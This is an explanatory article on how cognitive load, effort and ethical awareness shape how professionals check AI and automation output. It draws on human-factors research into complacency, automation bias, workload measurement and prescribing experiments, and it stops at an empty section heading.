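# How cognitive load and ethical awareness affect professionals' use of AI tools

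## What professionals do when they check AI output

Doctors, lawyers, programmers and office workers now use AI tools to draft reports, summarise records, write code and suggest diagnoses. The tools make mistakes, and the professional who signs the result is normally still responsible for it. Professionals therefore spend a growing share of their work judging text, code or advice they did not write. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, studied a similar problem long before generative AI, in pilots and plant operators who supervised automatic systems. Medical researchers also studied it in doctors using software that warns about dangerous prescriptions.

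Cognitive load and ethical awareness may both affect how professionals check AI output. Cognitive load is the demand that work places on a person's limited working memory and attention. Ethical awareness means noticing that a use of AI affects other people's interests or involves a professional duty. Overloaded people probably miss errors, and conscientious people probably look harder, but these effects are hard to test, partly because checking includes several activities and partly because "load" can mean several things.

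### One report, from request to signature

In a hypothetical case, an analyst at a consulting firm owes a client a twelve-page sales report by Friday. She gives an AI assistant the sales spreadsheet and her meeting notes and asks for a draft. The draft reads well, but it puts growth in the northern region at 14%, when the figure in the spreadsheet is 4%. It also leaves out a warehouse lease that expires in March, which is in her notes and which the client would very much want to know about.

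Differences can begin with the request. A busy analyst may paste in everything with a one-line instruction, without working out what a good report would have to contain, and then she has nothing to check the draft against. The spreadsheet is also confidential, and she can only decide whether she may put it into this tool if the question occurs to her. Psychologists who divide ethical decision-making into stages generally put noticing the ethical question first.

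She then reads the output. Verifying it means testing it against evidence other than the output itself, so if she sees "14%" and thinks it sounds about right, she hasn't verified it. Asking the assistant whether it is sure doesn't count either, because that only gets her more output. Checking the figure in the spreadsheet does count, even if the assistant told her which cell to look at.

Professionals who check AI output can still miss its errors. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera (2019), in *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors*, had 120 senior medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated system with a built-in drug reference. In some scenarios the system's alerts were faulty and gave no warning about a dangerous drug. Students opened the reference page for that drug in only 37 of 240 such scenarios, and in 17 of those 37 they prescribed it anyway, even though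 the page contained the information they needed. Evidently, people can fail to find the evidence, or find it and still not take it in.

The missing lease in the analyst's draft is harder to find than the wrong growth figure. She can check the figure by looking at one cell, but to discover the missing lease she has to compare the draft with all the notes, and nothing in the draft shows her where to look. The two checks differ in verification complexity, which is how much information a person must find and compare to tell whether an output is right. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) rated the tasks in 40 earlier studies on this property. The prescribing experiment varied it directly, with eight drugs to prescribe and nine extra facts about the patient in the complex scenarios, and three of each in the simple ones. Cognitive load plausibly impairs checking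 most when verification complexity is high. Ethical awareness might affect whether the analyst thinks she owes the client this check, and she may feel that obligation more strongly for a figure that will go into next year's budget than for a line of background.

If she leaves out the lease because it wasn't in the draft, she makes an omission error, which means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. Telling the client that the north grew by 14% would be a commission error, which means acting on the system's wrong advice. The same draft can easily lead to both, and a habit that protects against one, such as looking up every number, may do nothing to prevent the other.

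Next she accepts the draft, amends it or rejects it. She may recognise a fault and not act on it, especially at the end of the week. The catch rate, the share of wrong AI outputs that a person recognises as wrong, measures only recognition. If an analyst notices that the 14% is wrong but sends the report anyway, the error still counts as caught. A researcher who looks only at what she sent cannot distinguish her from someone who never noticed the error. The two problems would presumably need quite different remedies.

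Finally, she answers for the report. The client who planned around 14% will come to her, not to the software. But answering for a result differs from monitoring accountability, which is the expectation of having to justify to someone how one checked an AI output. A manager creates a lot of this expectation by asking which figures she traced to the spreadsheet, and none by asking only whether the report went out. If this changes her behaviour, it does so on Wednesday, while she is still reading, because she expects the question.

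### Load and effort

Invested effort is the mental work a person puts into a task, and it can be low even when the task is demanding. People often use "mental strain" to mean both the effort and the demand. For example, checking twelve pages against a spreadsheet and a stack of notes is demanding, but an analyst can skim the pages with little effort because nothing in the task forces a closer read.

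*Should we use the NASA-TLX in HCI?* (Babaei, Dingler and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 68 definitions of mental workload and sorts them by whether they refer to the load from the task, the person's effort, the resulting performance, or some interaction of these. The implications of a study depend on which of these it measured. An employer should lighten the job if people miss errors because it exceeds their capacity, but doing so may change nothing if they miss errors because they put in little effort. In an earlier analysis of their prescribing experiment, Lyell and colleagues expected high load to explain the omission errors, but students who made them experienced *lower* load than students who did not. A single load score can't show whether this is evidence against overload or a sign that those students put in less work and so felt less strain.

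The most popular instrument, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), makes the confusion worse. It is a questionnaire from aerospace research in the 1970s and 1980s, on which people rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, along with their effort, frustration and performance, after finishing it. *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, quotes the developers as saying that the first three scales concern the demands the task imposes, while the other three concern the person's interaction with the task. Researchers who combine all six into one score therefore mix load with effort. An analyst who skims an AI draft, finds it easy going and is pleased with the result will report a low workload, however much effort a proper check would have taken.

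*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they were more confident and rated their burden lower, including in cases where its help led them from a right answer to a wrong one.

Darejeh, Marcus and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing*, a review of 87 experiments, that ratings also depend on memory. They are otherwise fairly positive about NASA-TLX because its scores tended to move with task times and completion rates. Babaei and colleagues are much less positive. They compared NASA-TLX with a newer workload questionnaire in a controlled experiment and found little evidence that the two agreed or that either detected the differences interface researchers care about. Their experiment tested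 the scale directly, while the studies in the review mostly used it for other purposes and few reported formal validity figures, so the evidence against the scale is somewhat stronger. Matthews et al. go further and suggest that workload ratings may describe people's perceptions of themselves and be only loosely related to how they process the task.

Secondary tasks can measure cognitive load without a questionnaire. In one version that Darejeh and colleagues describe, people tap the desk once a second with one hand while they use a website with the other. When the main task gets harder, the tapping slows. This measures load throughout the task instead of once at the end, but the tapping can disturb the main task, which is a serious drawback if that task is spotting errors. Some scholars also object that the method measures spare attention and not load. The objection matters for checking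 AI output because someone who skims has plenty of attention to spare and will tap quite steadily.

Pupil size is the third common measure. Pupils widen when people do harder mental work, and a camera can record this without touching anyone. They also widen in dim light, so a change in screen brightness can be mistaken for a change in mental effort. *Comparing Eye-Tracking Metrics with the Driver Activity Load Index* lists emotional arousal, boredom, lack of sleep and caffeine as other influences on pupil size. The review *Pupil dilation as an index of effort in cognitive control tasks* gives two interpretations of the link between pupil size and mental work. Wider pupils may reflect the demands of the task or the effort a person exerts in response.

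None of these instruments measures how much work a thorough check would have taken. Experimenters can get around this by setting the load themselves and recording behaviour separately. Lyell and colleagues fixed the number of prescriptions and logged which reference pages students opened and for how long. In scenarios where students consulted the reference at all, they spent 24.7% of their time on it when there was an omission error and 28.4% when there was not. Viewing time is closer to a measure of effort than any rating, although a student can have a page open without thinking about it.

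### Complacency, bias and trust

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant, and so missing its failures. Suppose the assistant has given the analyst forty sound drafts in a row, and with the forty-first she stops opening the spreadsheet. That is complacency if the tool still gets figures wrong now and then and the client will act on them. It would not be if the tool almost never erred and the figures were trivial. The charge always presupposes some view of how much checking would have been enough, a point that accusations of complacency tend to skip. (Experiments on attention suggest how the drift comes about: other tasks draw people away from automation that usually works.)

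Automation bias means using a system's output in place of one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Here the analyst has the spreadsheet open and sees 4%, but she supposes that the assistant must have adjusted for something and leaves 14% in the report. She checked often enough but did not weigh what she found. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, uses the term similarly, to mean accepting automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. Its main example is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which radiologists reading mammograms often chose a wrong category after an AI had suggested it.

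Trust is an attitude and does not determine behaviour. One analyst may think the assistant excellent and still trace every figure because the firm requires it. Another may think it unreliable and send its drafts on unread because she has four due that day. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress the difference between what people feel about a system and what they do with its advice. A survey showing that lawyers trust a tool is therefore weak evidence about whether they check its output.

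Researchers draw these distinctions differently. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) treated trust as one of several influences on whether people use automation, and used "misuse" to mean overreliance, whose results include poor monitoring and biased decisions. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that complacency and automation bias are different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, and that attention is central to both. Lyell and colleagues treat too little verification both as a sign of complacency and as part of automation bias. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* defines automation bias as a tendency to *over-trust* automated suggestions, which includes an attitude in the definition of a behaviour. Studies that report different amounts of "automation bias" may have counted different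 things, so their results don't necessarily show that their participants differed.

### What counts as using AI well

Effective use of AI can mean many things, including speed, but where errors are the concern, the most useful meaning is appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong output, and under-reliance is rejecting right output. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported how often people decided correctly, but that figure alone can be a badly misleading measure of appropriate reliance.

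Suppose an AI tool produces 100 outputs, of which 10 are wrong. Reviewer A accepts all 100. Reviewer B rejects 6 of the 10 wrong ones, but also 6 of the 90 good ones.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs accepted (of 90) | 90 | 84 |
| Wrong outputs rejected (of 10) | 0 | 6 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 90 | 90 |
| Catch rate | 0% | 60% |

A and B both decide correctly 90 times, but A contributes nothing because A accepts every output. B approves 88 outputs, 4 of them wrong, so the error rate downstream is about 4.5% instead of 10%. With a better tool that errs once in 100 outputs, A's accuracy would rise to 99%, but A's catch rate would still be zero.

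A lets through six more errors than B, and B rejects six more good outputs than A. Leaving aside the time B spends checking, B is also the better reviewer to employ whenever a missed error does more harm than a needless rejection. That is nearly always true for a prescription or a client's budget, but probably not for the subject line of a newsletter.

Neither number shows whether the reviewers relied on the AI. B may have accepted the 84 good outputs because B had independently reached the same conclusions. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) criticizes counting acceptances because the count does not separate reliance from agreement. The usual fix is to ask people for their own answer first, show them the AI's advice, and let them revise. The informative cases are those where either the person's first answer or the AI's advice was right, but not both,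 and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) names the four possible outcomes. A person who was right and receives wrong advice can keep their answer (correct self-reliance) or switch (over-reliance). A person who was wrong and receives right advice can switch (correct AI reliance) or keep their answer (incorrect self-reliance).

This measure is cleverer than the catch rate, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used such a multi-step design. It fits the analyst poorly because the draft arrived before she had formed any view about northern growth, so she had no first answer. Twenty of the 22 experiments also tested lay people or crowd workers, who would not have to answer to a client afterwards. The catch rate is more practical for work that begins with a finished draft, but it requires someone to know which outputs were wrong. In an ordinary office nobody does, so the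 surest way to measure a catch rate is to plant the errors.

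## How attention moves away from automation that usually works

Human-factors researchers have planted errors in automated systems since the 1980s, mostly in simulated cockpits and control rooms, to find out whether people stop watching a system that usually works. The answer depends a good deal on people's other tasks.

### The job that automation leaves behind

The classic argument for expecting trouble comes from *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about process plants with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that designers automate a task because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator still has to check that the automatic system is working properly and take over when it isn't.

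People are bad at monitoring automation that usually works. Bainbridge concluded from vigilance studies, in which people watch a display for rare signals, that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Adding an alarm does not solve this, because somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working, and operators do not watch an alarm closely after it has worked well for a long time. Some plants required operators to log the readings to force them to look, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

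The operator also has no reliable standard to check the system against. Plant owners install a computer because it decides faster or better than a person. The operator can't rework its decisions as they happen, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the owners bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is odd to rely on human judgement to choose which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The problem is worse for AI output that the user can't recompute. The analyst with the sales report can recompute northern growth from two cells of her spreadsheet, but she could not redo a forecast that drew on thousands of variables.

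Checking also takes work. Bainbridge described a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well. Grier (2003) argues against the traditional view among researchers that vigilance tasks are tedious but undemanding, since people who do them give them high workload ratings on the NASA-TLX. The questionnaire has weaknesses, but these ratings suggest that boring work can be demanding.

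Bainbridge's paper is an argument with little data. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, also a critical reflection, revisits it with case studies from three fields and concludes that technology has become faster and more reliable but the ironies remain. To test whether people watch automation less when it works well, researchers had to make it fail and count who noticed.

### Experiments with planted failures

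An early experiment found almost no evidence that attention moves away from automation that usually works. In *A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task*, Thackray and Touchstone (1989) had 40 students watch a simulated radar display for two hours. Sixteen aircraft moved along two flight paths, and the students had to notice whenever two aircraft on the same path were at the same altitude. Half the students had a computer aid that flagged such pairs. The experimenters programmed it to miss two of the 24 pairs, one about a quarter of an hour into the session and one near the end. They predicted that students with the aid would come to depend on it, search less, and do worse on the missed pairs than students without it.

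The aided students noticed 35 of the 40 pairs that the computer missed (two for each of 20 students). The unaided students noticed 36 of the same 40. Aided students took 28 seconds on average to spot the first missed pair, compared with 14 for unaided students, but by the end of the session the gap was about two seconds and no longer statistically significant. The two groups rated their effort and attentiveness similarly.

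Thackray and Touchstone suggested motivation might explain this. They had told the aided students that backing up the computer was an important part of the job, and students in their earlier studies had taken such tasks quite seriously. They also warned against generalising from two hours in a laboratory to a real system that hardly ever fails. With only two failures per student, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Later work supports another explanation, that the students had nothing else to do, since everything they had to respond to appeared on one display.

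*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports two experiments with 40 participants, who operated a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main condition, they had three tasks at once. They did a tracking task by hand, constantly correcting a moving marker, and they managed the fuel. Automation handled the third task, watching the engine systems for malfunctions, but participants were supposed to notice and respond when it missed one.

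For some participants, the automation caught a steady share of malfunctions, either about 88% or a little over half. For others, it switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Participants with steady automation detected 33% of the malfunctions it missed, while those with varying automation detected 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes.

Then the experimenters took away the other two tasks. Participants who only had to monitor detected nearly all the failures, whether the automation was steady or varying. The displays and the automation were the same as before, so the earlier misses can't be explained by failures that were too hard to see or by participants who were unable to watch for half an hour. Participants missed failures when they had other tasks to do and no sign that the automation was changing.

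This also helps explain the earlier null result. The 1989 aid caught 22 of 24 pairs, or about 92%, so it was at least as reliable as the better automation of 1993. Reliability therefore doesn't explain why one group stayed alert and the other didn't. The two studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive, but the 1993 experiments support the same conclusion on their own.

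Even the better automation in the 1993 study failed far more often than anything a company would put in a cockpit. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) made the automation fail only once in a session, and about half of the participants who were doing several tasks noticed. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 33%, because it is the share of people who caught a single failure, while the 33% is the share of failures caught. But a system that fails once in half an hour is still unreliable by most standards, and it would be surprising if people noticed more often when a system failed once a year.

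In two later studies, reported in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, Bailey and Scerbo (2007) had participants fly a simulated aircraft by hand while monitoring automated systems. Participants monitored the systems less well as the automation became more reliable, as they gained experience with it, and as the monitoring became more complex. Singh, Tiwari and Singh tested 120 people who were not pilots and also found more complacency when the automation's reliability was constant and high.

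An employer therefore can't assume that halving a tool's errors will halve the errors that reach the client. In an invented example, a tool gets 10 outputs in 100 wrong and its user catches 6 of them, so 4 get through. The vendor then halves the error rate to 5 in 100, but the user relaxes and catches only 1, so 4 still get through. The experiments don't imply that the two effects cancel exactly, as they do here.

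A rival explanation is that people miss failures because they have too little to do. In *Attention and automation*, Young and Stanton (2002) propose that a person's capacity for attention shrinks when their workload falls, leaving less available when they need it. If that were the main cause of the 1993 result, the participants who only monitored should have done worst, but they did best. The theory might still apply to long, quiet stretches with no other work, which these half-hour sessions didn't test.

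### How skipping one check leads to skipping the next

In their review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap, and they offer a model of how both develop. The model begins with a person's readiness to check less. That readiness depends partly on features of the automation, such as its reliability, its consistency and how much of the job it does. It also depends on the person's attitudes and current state (a tired person may be more willing to leave the work to the system), and on the situation, above all how many other tasks need attention.

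When people are very ready to rely on automation and have something else to do, they move their attention away from the automated task. They may stop looking at the underlying information, or keep looking but take in less of it. Either way, their understanding of what is happening becomes incomplete. This gap causes no harm and goes unnoticed as long as the automation is right, but it leads to an error of omission or commission when the automation fails.

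The model also has a feedback loop. Because the automation is usually right, skipping a check usually saves time and does no harm. The person learns that skipping is safe and becomes more willing to skip the next check. The analyst might trace every figure in the first few drafts, then only the headline figures, then only those that look odd. She never has to decide to stop checking, because each cutback seems reasonable when the last one caused no apparent problems.

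People pay more attention to automation again after they notice it fail. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) compared this effect with that of a run of good advice. In their experiment, 88 engineering students used an automated aid that diagnosed faults in a simulated life-support system. Some used it for half an hour and others for two hours before it gave a critical wrong diagnosis at the end of the session. Half of each group had also seen it fail at the very start. Failures had a stronger effect than a run of good advice, which is why some trainers include deliberate failures. But this helps only when people find out about the failure. An analyst who has stopped opening the spreadsheet will learn of the 14% only if the client complains, which could be months later or never.

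The loop may not require laziness or misplaced trust. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation (2000)* describes a computer simulation of a human operator, based on a network that learns by adjusting the strength of its connections. The simulation reproduces the basic complacency effect, the difference between steady and varying reliability, and the recovery that occurs when the automation hands control back to the operator from time to time. Such a network has no attitudes, so ordinary learning may be enough to produce the pattern. However, psychologists already knew these results, and reproducing known results is an easier test than predicting new ones.

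Most of the participants in these experiments were students or other non-experts, but Parasuraman and Manzey's review gives little reason to expect a surgeon or a senior lawyer to be different. They found complacency in experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove it. They also found automation bias in both individuals and teams, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it. Expertise helps people recognise an error they are looking at, but here their attention is elsewhere. The conclusion about instructions is also some evidence against Thackray and Touchstone's guess that their students stayed alert because of what the experimenters had told them.

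### Whether complacency is just a label

Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, rejected the concept of complacency. They argued that it is a folk term, an everyday word that takes the place of an explanation. Suppose an investigator concludes that a pilot missed a warning because of complacency. If the only evidence of complacency is the missed warning, the conclusion explains nothing, and no finding could prove it wrong.

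This is a fair criticism of many accident reports. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on the use of the term in safety investigations, describes an analysis by British rail investigators of accidents and near misses among track workers going back to 2005. "Complacency and over familiarity" was the most common factor in their classification and appeared in 75% of cases. A category that fits three-quarters of all cases is probably not doing much to tell them apart. In a near miss outside Doncaster in 2015, a team walked back from a work site after lunch on a line where trains were still running. They had walked the same way earlier without trouble, and afterwards they all agreed that complacency was a factor. The useful information is that the earlier walk had gone fine. Calling them complacent adds some blame and not much else. (There was no automation involved, either, though the story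 fits the feedback loop rather well.)

Dekker and Hollnagel's objection applies less to the experiments. Parasuraman and colleagues varied the number of tasks and the steadiness of the automation and measured how detection changed, rather than inferring complacency from missed failures. The result could easily have gone the other way, as it had in 1989. However, their detection rates are only indirect evidence of where people's attention went, so the objection still has some force. Answering it requires a record of what people looked at.

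In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, three-quarters of them received a diagnosis from an automated aid, which they could check by clicking to open the relevant tank levels, flow meters and graphs. Each reading stayed visible for only ten seconds, so the computer log shows what the students opened and for how long. They also had other duties, including recording the carbon dioxide level every minute. After a long run of correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one.

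Eighteen students followed the aid's wrong diagnosis. Seven of them had skipped some of the readings they needed, as one would expect of complacent people. The other 11 had opened every necessary reading, and the readings plainly contradicted the diagnosis. Of the students who worked without an aid, 93% identified the fault correctly, so it wasn't particularly hard.

The students who caught the error slowed down when they reached the contradictory readings, while those who missed it spent as long on each reading as they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues took this to mean that those students were "looking but not seeing". They thought poor understanding was an unlikely cause because the students had been trained thoroughly. In their second experiment, they asked participants right after the error what they had checked and what the readings had been. Some participants erred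 because they checked incompletely, some because they didn't take in what they saw, and some because they discounted a contradiction they knew about.

The critics are right that the word "complacency" covers too much. It describes both people who skip the evidence and people who open it but take nothing in, and a rule that staff must open the source file would help only the first group. But these behaviours are real, and researchers can measure them whether or not an accident follows.

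### When skipping a check is sensible

Moray and Inagaki (2000) raised a different objection in *Attention and Complacency*. They argued that someone with several things to watch *should* look less often at the reliable ones. Even a person who divides their attention perfectly will miss a failure that happens while they are looking elsewhere. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove that anyone checked too little, unless one can show how much checking was warranted. In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, they added that calling people complacent blames them for what may be the fault of a badly designed system.

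For a single AI output, the calculation is fairly simple. It needs four quantities:

- *p* is the probability that the output contains an error.
- *d* is the chance that a check finds the error if there is one.
- *L* is the loss if the error gets through.
- *c* is the cost of the check.

Without a check, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With a check, the person always loses *c*, and also loses *L* when the check misses an error, so the expected total is *c* + *p* × (1 − *d*) × *L*. The check is worth doing if this total is smaller than *p* × *L*, which simplifies to *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

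Suppose an analyst needs 10 minutes to check the growth figures in a draft, and the check catches 60% of errors. A wrong figure that reaches the client leads to 500 minutes of corrections and apologetic meetings. If 5% of drafts contain such an error, the check saves an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 500 = 15 minutes, so it is worth doing. If a better tool lowers the rate to 1%, the check saves only 3 minutes, and she is right to skip it even if the next draft turns out to contain an error. The break-even point is an error in about one draft in 30.

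People seem to economise in this way. Over the first life-support experiment, students opened fewer of the helpful but non-essential readings but kept opening more than 90% of the essential ones. They cut back on essential checks mainly for the most complex faults, which they had to check by intervening in the system and watching what happened. This was most noticeable among students whose aid did the most for them. The rule predicts less checking where *c* is high, so much of this could be sensible, and it would be unfair to count every unopened reading as complacency.

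Other results fit the rule badly. The 11 students who opened all the readings and still followed the wrong diagnosis did all the work of checking and gained nothing from it, which no one weighing effort against benefit would choose to do. The 33% detection rate in 1993 also includes people whose automation missed nearly half of the malfunctions. It is hard to see how such weighing would have led them to look away from automation that unreliable.

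The rule also shows how load could reduce checking without anyone being careless. When the analyst has four reports due, ten minutes spent checking one comes out of the others, and losing those ten minutes might matter as much as losing 20 normally would. At an error rate of 5%, the check is then no longer worthwhile. If she is so tired that she would find only 30% of errors, the expected saving falls to 7.5 minutes, which is less than the ten minutes the check takes even without the other deadlines. Following the rule would then mean that people who check badly check less, which would be a terrible policy even though the arithmetic is correct. A sensible manager would give her more time or give the check to someone else.

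The value of a check depends on whose losses are included in *L*. Suppose that the analyst would lose only 100 of the 500 minutes and the client would lose the rest. The check is then worth 3 minutes to her and 15 to the two of them together. Skipping it is rational from her own point of view but still fails the client. By Moray and Inagaki's argument, a person who skips a check after weighing the real stakes is not at fault, but someone who has counted only their own share of the loss hasn't weighed those stakes.

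The hardest quantity to know is *p*. Forty good drafts in a row are weaker evidence of a tool's reliability than they seem, because a tool with errors in 5% of its drafts will produce such a run about 13% of the time (0.95 to the power of 40). For a tool with errors in 1% of drafts, the figure is 67%, so the run favours the better tool but does not rule out the worse one. This also assumes that the analyst knows the forty drafts were good. If she stopped opening the spreadsheet after the tenth, all she knows about the other thirty is that nobody has complained. The simple rule does not account for the fact that a check may catch an error and also provides information about how often errors occur, which the analyst needs when deciding on later checks. An occasional check can therefore be worthwhile even when the rule, applied to that draft alone, would mean skipping it.

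Most of the experiments don't include this calculation, and simulations mostly lack the real costs and losses it requires. These experiments therefore can't show whether the people who missed failures were at fault.

### From gauges to documents

Someone watching engine gauges has to catch a malfunction while it lasts; in the radar experiment, an undetected change disappeared after 90 seconds. An analyst can take a break from a draft and return to it, so Bainbridge's half-hour limit probably matters much less to her. Participants in the flight simulation also had to look at several things at once, while the analyst's other reports wait in a queue. None of these experiments tested whether a queue draws attention away as simultaneous tasks do, but it seems likely, since skipping a check saves time in both cases and usually has no bad consequences.

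In the analyst's job, the spreadsheet corresponds to the gauge and the draft corresponds to the automation's messages, but it is easy to mistake the draft for the gauge. She can therefore read the draft slowly and feel careful without monitoring anything.

In another respect, documents are probably harder to monitor than gauges. The students in the radar experiment also had to watch for three Xs replacing an aircraft's altitude. They never missed the Xs, and found them about as quickly at the end of two hours as at the beginning. To find two aircraft at the same altitude, they had to compare numbers, and students without the aid slowed from an average of 19.8 seconds in the first hour to 30.4 in the second. Thackray and Touchstone concluded that prolonged monitoring mainly impairs the detection of events that take some mental work to recognise. Errors in AI drafts usually take such work.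 Bainbridge recommended that automatic systems should fail obviously, but an incorrect "14%" in a draft looks the same as a correct figure.

AI tools are good at some tasks and poor at others, and this variation might help people stay alert, as varying reliability did in the 1993 study. But the participants in that study could see the malfunctions on their display. The analyst sees the variation only if she checks the tool's work, so a tool whose reliability varies a lot may look consistent to her.

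The life-support experiments come closest to the analyst's situation. The aid gave a specific answer, the students could open the evidence with a click, and they could find the error only by comparing the two. But they needed only two to four readings for most faults and had learned which ones to open, whereas nobody can give the analyst a similar list for the missing warehouse lease. The students also had no client. It would be a mistake to apply their error rates to office work, although the kinds of mistakes they made may well occur there too. Experiments on clinical decision support are closer still to professional work, because the person receives advice about a patient and has to weigh it against the record.

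## Whether higher cognitive load makes people follow wrong advice

A large prescribing experiment found no sign that complexity or interruptions made people more likely to follow a machine's mistakes, and the students who missed errors had lower load than those who caught them. Yet writers on medical AI often state as fact that overload has this effect. *Toward fairness in artificial intelligence for medical image analysis*, for example, lists multiple-task overload, complexity and fatigue among the things that make overreliance worse. The idea is plausible, and probably right for some kinds of load.

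### Where the claim comes from

Papers claiming that higher cognitive load makes people follow wrong advice often cite a 2012 review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, which lists workload, task complexity and time pressure among the influences on automation bias. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites it for the argument that time pressure raises cognitive load and so makes people rely more on automation.

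Workload, complexity and time pressure make a job more demanding in different ways. A second task pulls attention away from the first. A complex case contains more facts than a person can comfortably hold in mind and compare. A deadline leaves less time for checking. Evidence about one of these may not apply to the others. The evidence is best for competing tasks, because participants in the 1993 flight simulation caught nearly all the failures when they had nothing else to do.

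Many human-factors researchers held that automation bias occurs only when people do several things at once. Lyell and Coiera examined that view in a 2017 review, screening 890 papers and keeping 40, only six of them from health care. They found the bias in single tasks too, typically when people were diagnosing a problem rather than monitoring a system, and when the advice was complex to verify. So a person doing a single task may still follow wrong advice if checking it takes enough work.

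Lyell and Coiera thought that automation bias was associated with the cognitive load people experience in decision tasks, and suggested reducing that load. They inferred this association from how complex the tasks were to verify. However, tasks that are hard to verify also differ from easy ones in many other ways, and few of the 40 studies they reviewed reported whether the bias was statistically significant compared with a control condition.

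Goddard and colleagues later ran an experiment in which general practitioners chose drugs for patient scenarios. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues report in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* that, without computer advice, the doctors were less accurate on difficult scenarios than on medium ones, but that difficulty did not affect how often they followed wrong advice.

### The prescribing experiment

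Lyell and colleagues varied interruptions as well as complexity in their prescribing experiment with 120 senior medical students, and reported the results in three papers between 2017 and 2019. Each student worked through nine patient scenarios, each with one plainly unsafe prescription. In a third of the scenarios, the system gave no alerts. In another third, it correctly warned about the unsafe prescription. In the rest, it missed the unsafe prescription and raised a false alarm about a safe one.

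Within each third, one scenario had three drugs to prescribe, one had three drugs and an interruption, and one had eight drugs. The interruption came while the student was reading about a drug. They had to find three pieces of information, remember them and calculate a dose before continuing.

The first paper, from 2017, reports how often students made each kind of error:

| | Three drugs | Three drugs and an interruption | Eight drugs |
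|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the unsafe prescription, no alerts | 46% | 55% | 48% |
| Missed it, correct alerts | 8% | 8% | 9% |
| Missed it, faulty alerts | 79% | 79% | 75% |
| Withheld the safe drug, no alerts | 3% | 6% | 13% |
| Withheld it, faulty alerts | 69% | 59% | 64% |

Correct alerts helped the students greatly. Faulty ones raised omission errors by 24 to 33 percentage points compared with no alerts, and well over half of the students followed the false alarm. Lyell and colleagues had told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong, that they should always double-check, and that they should go by the drug reference if it disagreed with an alert.

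The design may have inflated the omission errors because the false alarm and the missing warning always occurred in the same scenario. A student who had just dealt with the alarm could easily assume that the system had found the problem. An assistant that gave no alerts at all might have misled fewer people.

Neither complexity nor interruptions made the bias worse. When alerts were faulty, students missed the unsafe prescription slightly less often among eight drugs than among three, but the difference was well within chance. Interruptions barely changed the rate of omission errors. Students made somewhat fewer commission errors when interrupted, though this difference could also have been due to chance.

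These null results have limits. Lyell and colleagues recruited enough students to detect a 25-point effect of faulty alerts, which is much larger than anyone would expect from five extra drugs. A simple calculation from the error rates suggests that complexity could have raised omission errors by five or six points without the experiment showing it. The interruptions were also mild, since students had plenty of time to resume their work and their half-finished orders were still on the screen. The interruption came only when a student was reading about a drug, and the comparison excluded students who never triggered it, including 36 of the 120 in the scenario without alerts. This presumably removed some of the people who checked least.

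Lyell and colleagues also questioned whether the complex scenarios were harder, because students without alerts missed about as many unsafe prescriptions when a scenario had eight drugs as when it had three. Their second paper, from 2018, partly resolves this doubt. Students reported that the eight-drug scenarios were significantly more demanding, so the experiment did raise cognitive load, but errors did not increase.

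In the same paper, students who made omission errors had lower cognitive load than the others. Students who made commission errors did not differ from the others in load.

The third paper, from 2019, examined how students used the drug reference. Students who used it spent about 34% of their time reading it when they had no alerts, 27% with faulty alerts and 18% with correct ones. Because the experimenters decided which scenarios had alerts, we can be confident that the alerts caused students to check less. Of the students who looked up the drug after a false alarm, 46% still followed the alarm and withheld the drug, although the page contradicted it.

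Some of this had little to do with automation. Even with the alerts switched off, 35% of the students who opened the page on the unsafe drug prescribed it. Most of them rated their knowledge of medicines as no better than fair, and a student who doesn't understand a warning will miss it whether or not a computer has indicated that the drug is safe.

Lyell and colleagues also point out that they set no time limits and gave students no competing demands like those of a hospital ward. Even in the uninterrupted scenarios, more than three-quarters of the students missed the unsafe prescription when the alerts were faulty. Automation bias clearly doesn't require overload, but this result doesn't show whether overload adds to it.

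### Demand and effort

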